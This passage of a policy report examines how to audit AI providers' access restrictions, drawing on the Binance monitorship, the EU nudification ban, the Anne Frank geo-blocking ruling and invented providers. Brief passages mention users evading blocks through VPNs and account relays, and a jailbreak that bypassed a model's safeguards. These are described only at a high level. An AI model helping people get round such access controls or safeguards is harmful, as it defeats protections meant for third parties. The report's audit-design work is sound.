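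The three news organisations are not three independent sources, because they drew at least partly on the same investigation by the same group of employees. If those employees had misread the transactions, all the reports would be wrong. The later court case adds some support from outside the company. On 15 September 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked a court to let them seize about $61 million in cryptocurrency. They alleged that Iran had laundered over $1.5 billion in oil money and that two Chinese entities had used Binance accounts to do it, according to Hindustan Times' *US moves to forfeit over $61 million in cryptocurrency* (2026). Binance is not a defendant, and the prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations.

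The latest official position dates from 9 October, when Tysen Duva, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told Bloomberg that the department was reviewing whether Binance had kept to its 2023 settlement. Duva did not say that Binance had breached it, and the authorities have not accused the company or its staff of wrongdoing (채, 2026, *美 법무부, 바이낸스 43억 달러 합의 이행 조사*). If the department found a breach, it could prosecute Binance again on the charges the settlement resolved. *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (FintecDaily, 2026) noted that the investigation may also end without any charges.

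A further press report, on 1 December, said that a former executive who ran part of Binance's Latin American business had exchanged money with users whose transactions investigators linked to drug trafficking. Company records showed that Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive and referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026). Binance's inquiry did not establish why the executive made the transfers, and the *Times*, which broke the story, found no sign of criminal charges. The delay matters more for an audit than the executive's motives because it is another gap between flagging a problem and acting on it.

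### Data access

Two monitors with legal backing should have been able to settle most of these questions, but it isn't clear how much they could see. The House members cited reports that Binance had blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier requests for information, and asked whether it had since complied. In a letter to FinCEN, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked whether the monitor had met delays or obstruction and whether it had filed any reports of misconduct. The Treasury wrote to Binance in 2026 to remind it to share "critical data records and documents, in a timely manner", according to Unchained's *Treasury Privately Demands Binance Comply With 2023 Monitoring Program*. The reminder suggests that the Treasury was unhappy with something, but it might also have been a precaution after bad press.

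The House members also asked whether all American users had left Binance's main exchange. Two and a half years after the plea, they evidently could not tell from public information whether the block worked.

An auditor of an AI provider will usually have less power than these monitors, so the terms of access need to be settled before the audit begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a system questions and read its answers will miss much of what matters. It calls for access to the model's inner workings, as well as to documents, data and the results of internal tests. For an access restriction, the documents matter far more than the inner workings, because even a perfect understanding of the model would not reveal that a sales manager can switch off the country block.

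Wherever possible, the auditor should query the provider's databases directly. If the auditor has to rely on an extract, comparing it with the provider's accounts helps to show whether it is complete. Suppose Dunlin's audited accounts show $100 million in revenue from API customers, but the customer list it gives the auditor adds up to only $90 million. The list is missing the customers who account for the other $10 million. They may be on an older billing system, or Dunlin may have left them out deliberately.

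Providers can fairly object to giving auditors open access to their records, which contain customers' private conversations and documents. But an auditor can calculate most of the measures without reading these. For example, the auditor can use account numbers, dates and revenue to calculate the time between an account being flagged and closed, then ask to see fuller files for a small sample on the provider's premises.

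### Independence and whistleblowers

A provider that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, limit the questions and decline to publish the answers. A regulator can reduce these risks by choosing the auditor and requiring the provider to pay a fixed fee regardless of the findings. The government chose Binance's monitors, but their position still depended on politics. *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that the Justice Department had paused its corporate monitorships for an informal review. The department ended the monitorship of the mining company Glencore early and dropped the requirement for one at Boeing. Binance has reportedly asked for relief too, but *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) described it as still under a monitor in late September 2026.

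Weiss notes that critics of monitorships say they are expensive or don't work. Problems at Binance reportedly continued for more than a year under supervision, which counts against the monitors. But outsiders don't know what the monitors told the authorities, so they can't tell whether the monitors missed the transactions, lacked the data or warned officials who then took no public action. Both monitors have kept quiet, as the job may require. A published summary, even one that gave only the number of refused requests and the median time to close a flagged account, would have answered part of the criticism.

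Employees are often the first to know that a restriction is failing, so the way a company treats them is also evidence, though it is usually hard to interpret. The *Times* reported that Binance disciplined at least four investigators for allegedly mishandling confidential client data, shortly after they reported the Iranian transactions. Both sides could be partly right, because someone who collects proof of wrongdoing may well copy files against the rules, and a company that wants to be rid of that person can then enforce a rule it normally ignores.

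An auditor can test the company's explanation by checking what happened to other employees who broke the same rule. If Binance dismissed people in marketing and engineering for similar mistakes, its account is more believable. The auditor can also check the dates, because a disciplinary case that began before the investigators reported their findings can't be retaliation for the report. Binance's spokesperson said the company could not comment on specific personnel cases, so the public has neither the dates nor the records of similar cases.

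Dismissing experienced investigators can also make a business look safer than it is, because the company may flag fewer accounts the following year. The auditor should compare the number of flags with the number of people looking for violations, but should also interpret staff numbers carefully. In November 2024 Binance planned to have 645 full-time compliance employees by the end of the year, and in February 2026 it said it had more than 1,500, about a quarter of its workforce. That is a large investment if both figures count the same jobs, but the number of employees matters less than what they are allowed to do when they find a large customer breaking the rules.

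Employees also need a way to reach the auditor without going through the company. An outside email address is enough if the auditor keeps senders' names confidential and the contract forbids the provider from punishing anyone for using it. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should check the records before treating a complaint as a finding.

### Staged compliance

A provider that knows an audit is coming can make its enforcement look better beforehand. Suppose Dunlin normally closes 20 resellers' accounts a week, then closes 600 in the fortnight before the auditor arrives. On the first day of the audit, Dunlin would appear to have acted on an excellent share of the accounts it had flagged. The auditor can guard against this by measuring a period that ended before anyone announced the audit, and by asking the provider to preserve its logs from the moment it learns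 of an audit. A burst of closures may also be innocent, because a new detector often finds a backlog in its first week. In that case, the engineers' records will show when they switched the detector on.

The least expensive protection is to repeat the outside tests without notice some months later. If 2 of 60 testers got in during the audit and 25 of 60 got in the following spring using the same methods, the difference is much too large to be chance, and Dunlin would have to show what had changed. Its staff may have lost a supplier of address data and struggled to replace it, or they may have loosened the block after the audit ended. The dates on which they changed the settings would help distinguish between these explanations.

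## What AI providers owe, and whether to judge them by effort or results

An audit might find that 12 of 60 testers got past a provider's block and that staff took nine days to close a reseller's account. Whether those figures are acceptable depends on what the provider owed, and to whom. Many of the restrictions that AI companies advertise are not required by law, but a company can still be liable for what it says about them.

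### What the law requires

| Restriction | Main source of the duty in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blocking embargoed countries such as Iran | US sanctions law, with licensed exceptions |
| Blocking China and companies controlled from there | The provider's own terms |
| Checking business customers' identities | The provider's own rules |
| Keeping children out | National laws for some services and content, otherwise the provider's own terms |
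| Vetting users of hacking capabilities | The provider's own rules, which can also form part of its compliance with EU law |
| Preventing sexual images of real people made without their consent | The EU's AI Act, since 2 December 2026 |

The US government can turn a promise into a legal duty overnight, as it did in June 2026 with its export control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that Anthropic's customers might also have duties, since a company's internal software could pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without the employee logging in to Claude. The Commerce Secretary's letter withdrawing the order, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the licence requirement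 for "deemed" exports, which occur when a foreign national gets access inside the United States.

Other US proposals concern companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it had not adopted the rule by the time the administration changed a year later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote use of controlled technology and punish violations. At the time BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

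The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress on 30 July. IAPS, a think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In early December, Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass export-control legislation as part of the annual defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

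Both the bill and the remote-access rule BIS issued in November are about access to chips. Someone in Shanghai who asks Claude to correct an essay uses a chip for a few seconds, but neither measure seems aimed at that kind of use.

Officials began enforcing much of the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to block users by country or check their identity. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 lists limiting API access to vetted users as one of the measures a developer may choose. A developer that cites a usage tier as proof of reduced risk should therefore expect officials to ask whether the tier works.

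A limited release may still fall under the EU AI Act, even if it goes only to invited European companies and none of them pays. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts testing before a model reaches the market but not testing in real-world conditions. It also treats free supply in the course of business as making a model available.

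### The EU's ban on "nudification"

The ban that took effect on 2 December is the closest European law comes to a written test for AI safeguards that sometimes fail. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the rule if it releases a system intended to produce such material. It can also break the rule with a general image editor, but only if all of the following are true:

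- The system's design or abilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains "reasonable and adequate" in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, including when users try foreseeable workarounds. If a workaround appears, the provider must take reasonable corrective action.

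The list of possible safeguards includes "usage restrictions", so limits on who may use a feature can count. But Grok's paywall of January 2026 would have been a poor defence, because it did not make subscribers' requests any less likely to succeed. The ban did not apply then, so this only illustrates how a regulator might reason today.

The ban also covers models that anyone can download, and their developers cannot switch off copies. Under the recital, what correction is reasonable therefore depends partly on how the developer released the system. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026), and national authorities can take unsafe products off the market. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises companies that offer image, video and audio models to revisit their safeguards.

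### How a voluntary promise can bind

A provider can usually relax a rule it made itself, but until it does, it may be liable for describing the rule falsely. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. A first case often ends in an order to stop, and the company can be fined for breaking that order.

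Suppose Lapwing, the invented provider that excludes Country X, tells parents that children cannot open accounts, although its only age check is a box for entering a birth date. Parents might leave a child alone with a computer because of that claim, so it clearly matters. A false claim about blocking Country X is harder to fit into consumer law, since few people choose a chatbot because it blocks a country, though a business might if it wants to keep the tool from its foreign competitors.

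Contracts mainly give the provider rights against its customers. Anthropic's data agreement for schools includes the list of supported regions in its terms, so a school that lets people use Claude elsewhere breaks its contract. The school must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, so Anthropic can't easily say it had no way to ask. But the regions clause does not by itself oblige Anthropic to act against a school that breaks it, and a member of the public who worries about access from China has no contract to enforce. A large customer could negotiate for more, such as a duty to report known breaches of the country block.

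Companies that sell shares to the public also answer to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the prospectus for its share offering. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for a materially misleading statement in such a document even if nobody intended to mislead. For most later statements, investors must prove intent or, in many courts, recklessness.

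According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its export-control compliance measures had not always been effective, that it had voluntarily disclosed noncompliance, and that third parties had got around its controls. It also warned that the government might again restrict its models or limit its dealings with customers linked to China, and that even a perceived failure to keep out foreign state actors could damage its business.

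Anthropic was candid on an important point when it said that evasion was already happening. A warning that evasion "could" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it already does. But as Zhou summarises the filing, investors learn that the controls sometimes fail, not how often. The passage also limits what Anthropic can safely say in future. If an executive announced next year that nobody in China could reach Claude, investors could point to the prospectus as evidence that the company knew otherwise.

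Consumer law, contracts and securities law mostly protect people who deal with the provider. A hospital attacked by a hacker who lied to get into the provider's vetted programme may be neither a customer nor a shareholder. It would then need another claim, such as negligence, and would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care.

### Anne Frank's manuscripts

A European copyright case gives the clearest answer so far to whether a block is legally inadequate because people can get past it with a VPN. Copyright in parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium and many other countries. In September 2021, the Anne Frank Foundation and other institutions put a free scholarly edition on a Belgian website. The site blocked visitors from countries where copyright still applied and required users to declare that they were in a country where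 it did not.

The Anne Frank Fonds, a separate Swiss body that holds the copyright, sued. It argued in essence that the manuscripts should not be online unless the block was impossible to bypass, according to TorrentFreak's *Adviser of EU’s Highest Court Backs VPN Neutrality*. A Dutch court found that the publishers had taken reasonable measures, and the Fonds lost its appeal. The Dutch Supreme Court then referred the case, C-788/24, to the EU's highest court. That court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, sided with the publishers.

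The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 9 July 2026 that a state-of-the-art block can be legally effective even if a VPN gets past it (*Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking*, 2026). The Dutch court must decide whether the block in this case meets that standard.

The Court's reasoning depends heavily on the harm of blocking legitimate readers. If the publishers were liable for every VPN user in Amsterdam, they might take the site down, and readers in Brussels would lose a work they were entitled to read. That would give Dutch copyright what the Court called an "excessive territorial scope", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough*. The Court considered the available technology, its cost, its practicality and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. It declined to require a stricter system just because one would be harder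 to evade.

"State of the art" therefore does not require the strongest control anyone could build, but it still excludes token measures. The Court gave no weight to the users' declarations because they depended on honesty and could not stop anyone. Binance's pop-up, which let Americans certify that they were not American, would fail for the same reason.

If the block proved ineffective, the publishers would be responsible rather than VPN companies, because a VPN company merely supplies general internet infrastructure. A relay operator who pools Claude accounts and sells access to them does much more, so this part of the ruling may not protect relays.

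Applying the case to AI needs some care. It interprets EU copyright law, so it offers no defence against OFAC, which can penalise a company without showing fault. The readers in Brussels also had a strong claim to a work in the public domain, whereas few people have a comparable claim to a model that can break into power stations, so a stricter check could be proportionate for such a model. The operator of a free website also knows little about its visitors beyond their IP addresses. An AI provider may have payment records, a history of use and reports from outsiders, and a state-of-the-art block should use them.

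### Results, effort and the state of the art

The simplest standard looks only at results:

1. A restriction exists to keep certain people out.
2. The leak rate shows how well it does so.
3. A provider can lower its leak rate if it is willing to bear the cost.
4. Therefore, a provider meets its duty if its leak rate stays below a set limit, and otherwise breaches it.

The great advantage of this standard is that a company cannot meet it with good intentions or a thick compliance manual. But the measured rate depends partly on luck. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a provider passes if no more than 6 of 60 testers get in. A provider with a true leak rate of 8% would fail about one test in five, and one with a true rate of 12% would pass about two in five. A provider can also meet almost any limit by turning away many customers who are entitled to access.

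The order of June 2026 shows that a limit of zero can lead a provider to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did because it could not verify nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the reason for the order, a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, and that recalling models because of them would essentially halt new releases. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but not against a limit of 5%.

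Defenders of a results standard can fix the other problems by testing more people, specifying the methods and setting a second limit on false blocks. They can also weight leaks by seriousness. Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A regulator could adapt this to access by counting a stranger admitted to Mythos 5 far more heavily than one admitted to a model available everywhere. The regulator should set the scale itself, because Anthropic described the June bypass as minor and so has an interest in a scale that ranks such incidents low.

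The case for an effort standard starts from what the provider controls:

1. A provider controls its own conduct but not how hard outsiders try to evade it.
2. It is unfair to blame a company for something outside its control.
3. Therefore, a provider meets its duty if it takes reasonable steps, even if some people still get through.

The main danger is that a provider spends heavily on steps that achieve nothing. Lapwing could spend $5 million on document checks, learn that resellers were paying villagers to pass them, and still cite the $5 million when a regulator complained. An effort standard can even encourage this, because the steps that are easiest to show a regulator may not be the useful ones. The answer is to judge steps by what the provider knew when it took them. If Lapwing learned about the villagers in March and still relied on the same check in December, it was no longer taking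 reasonable steps, however much it had spent.

A state-of-the-art standard compares the provider with others:

1. No restriction is perfect, so a fair test is what a provider could achieve.
2. The best measures in use elsewhere are good evidence of that.
3. A provider with weaker measures admits people it could have stopped.
4. Therefore, a provider meets its duty if its measures match the best available, allowing for their cost and the harm they do to entitled users.

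If every AI company is lax, a lax control may count as the state of the art, and none of them has much reason to improve first. An American court dealt with this problem in 1932, in a case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. Its owners had not fitted it with a working radio that could have warned the crew of a storm. Few tug owners had fitted radios, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available device. A regulator could similarly point out that banks routinely ask businesses who owns them, even if most AI companies do not.

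Another weakness is that a provider may own excellent tools and switch them off for its favourite customers. Suppose again that three providers each let through 20% of attempts, for different reasons:

| Cause of the leak | Results, with a 10% limit | Effort | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| New relays open as staff close old ones | Fails | Passes | Passes if its detection is as good as others' |
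| The address database is years out of date | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sales staff exempt customers who spend enough | Fails | Fails | May pass if the regulator examines only the software |

All three would pass on results with a 25% limit, and no other limit could separate them, because they have the same leak rate. A purely technical examination can miss the worst conduct of the three, but a regulator applying an effort standard will catch it if the regulator can see the exemptions.

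The EU's nudification rule draws on all three standards. Its recital calls for state-of-the-art safeguards, evidence that they reduce the banned output, and correction when they fail, but it sets no numerical limit. Under sanctions law, results determine whether a company is liable, and effort plays a large part in setting the penalty.

For most country blocks and age gates, it would be sensible to treat a high leak rate as a reason to investigate, and to judge the provider on its measures and response. Results should count for more in a hacking tier, where one wrong admission could do great damage and users are few enough for staff to examine each one.

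### The incentive not to look

All of this depends on information that providers have some reason not to collect. If Lapwing's engineers measure its leak rate and find it is 20%, lawyers may obtain the figure in a lawsuit. The company's claim that it "blocks" Country X is then harder to defend as an honest mistake, and if managers postpone the repair, the delay starts to look like reckless disregard. OFAC can punish deliberate ignorance severely, but it first has to show why the company did not measure its leaks.

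The usual remedy, a smaller fine for companies that report themselves, may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it would cost Lapwing $3 million to measure and repair its leaks, and the fine for past leaks is $10 million. A regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the past leaks if Lapwing keeps no figures and a 30% chance if it does.

| Rule | Expected cost of never measuring | Expected cost of measuring and repairing |
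|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1 million | $6 million |
| No fine if the company reports and repairs its leaks | $1 million | $3 million |
| Protection for employees who report, raising the chance of discovery to 40% in either case | $4 million | $7 million |
| No fine for reported leaks, plus protection for employees | $4 million | $3 million |
| Duty to measure, with an $8 million fine for failing to do so | $9 million | $6 million |

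In this example, forgiving the fine halves what the company pays for being honest, but staying ignorant still costs less. Protecting employees makes ignorance riskier, but not enough to make looking worthwhile. The two remedies together make honesty the company's best choice. The result could differ with other numbers, and forgiving the fine can work alone where repairs are cheap or discovery is likely. In general, though, a discount for disclosure has little effect on a company that expects nobody to find out.

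A duty to measure works more directly, because a regulator can easily see who has filed nothing. But companies may measure badly. Lapwing, for example, could send 60 testers to connect openly from Country X, watch the block refuse them all and report no leaks. The regulator would have to specify the methods or commission some of the tests itself. It should also keep the detailed results confidential at first, because otherwise a provider that tested itself harder than its rivals did would appear to have the worst block.

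The EU recital suggests another remedy, making the provider prove that its safeguards work. The safeguards must "demonstrably" reduce the banned output, and a company that has never tested them will struggle to show this. Missing figures then become a problem for the company instead of the regulator. This requirement could be harsh on small firms, so the amount of proof should depend on the provider's size and the product's danger.

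Some companies do choose to look for failures in their safeguards. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it study jailbreaks, although it said the policy hurt its relationships with customers. After the June order, it invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through a new reporting programme and promised to notify the government quickly of significant ones. It had strong reasons to do so, because it had just lost the use of its best models for more than two weeks. These measures also concern what users can make a model do. When Anthropic announced the programme, it made no comparable promise to report how many people get past its country block.

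### A truthful partial block

Where no law requires a restriction, a provider could reasonably choose a partial one and say that it is partial. Lapwing might write, "We refuse connections that appear to come from Country X. We do not try to detect VPNs." It could keep that promise cheaply, without collecting passports or inconveniencing people on company VPNs. It would be unfair to call the block a sham just because some people in Country X still got in.

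Such a statement probably helps evaders very little, since anyone who tried a VPN would discover the same thing within minutes. Lapwing could also describe the kind of gap it accepts while keeping its detection rules secret.

The objection has more force when a leak would hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The more a restriction protects such people, the less a provider can defend its weakness by having described it truthfully. A company that openly offered attack tools to anyone with an email address would be honest but dangerously careless. Parents can act on a warning that an age gate is weak, but the future victims of a cyberattack can do little with a warning that access to hacking tools is weakly restricted.

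Exemptions for large customers are a harder case. If Lapwing published a rule that customers spending over $1 million a year could connect from Country X, it would no longer be deceiving anyone about its block. Regulators and other customers could then judge the arrangement. A provider that has such an exemption but is unwilling to publish it should have to explain why.
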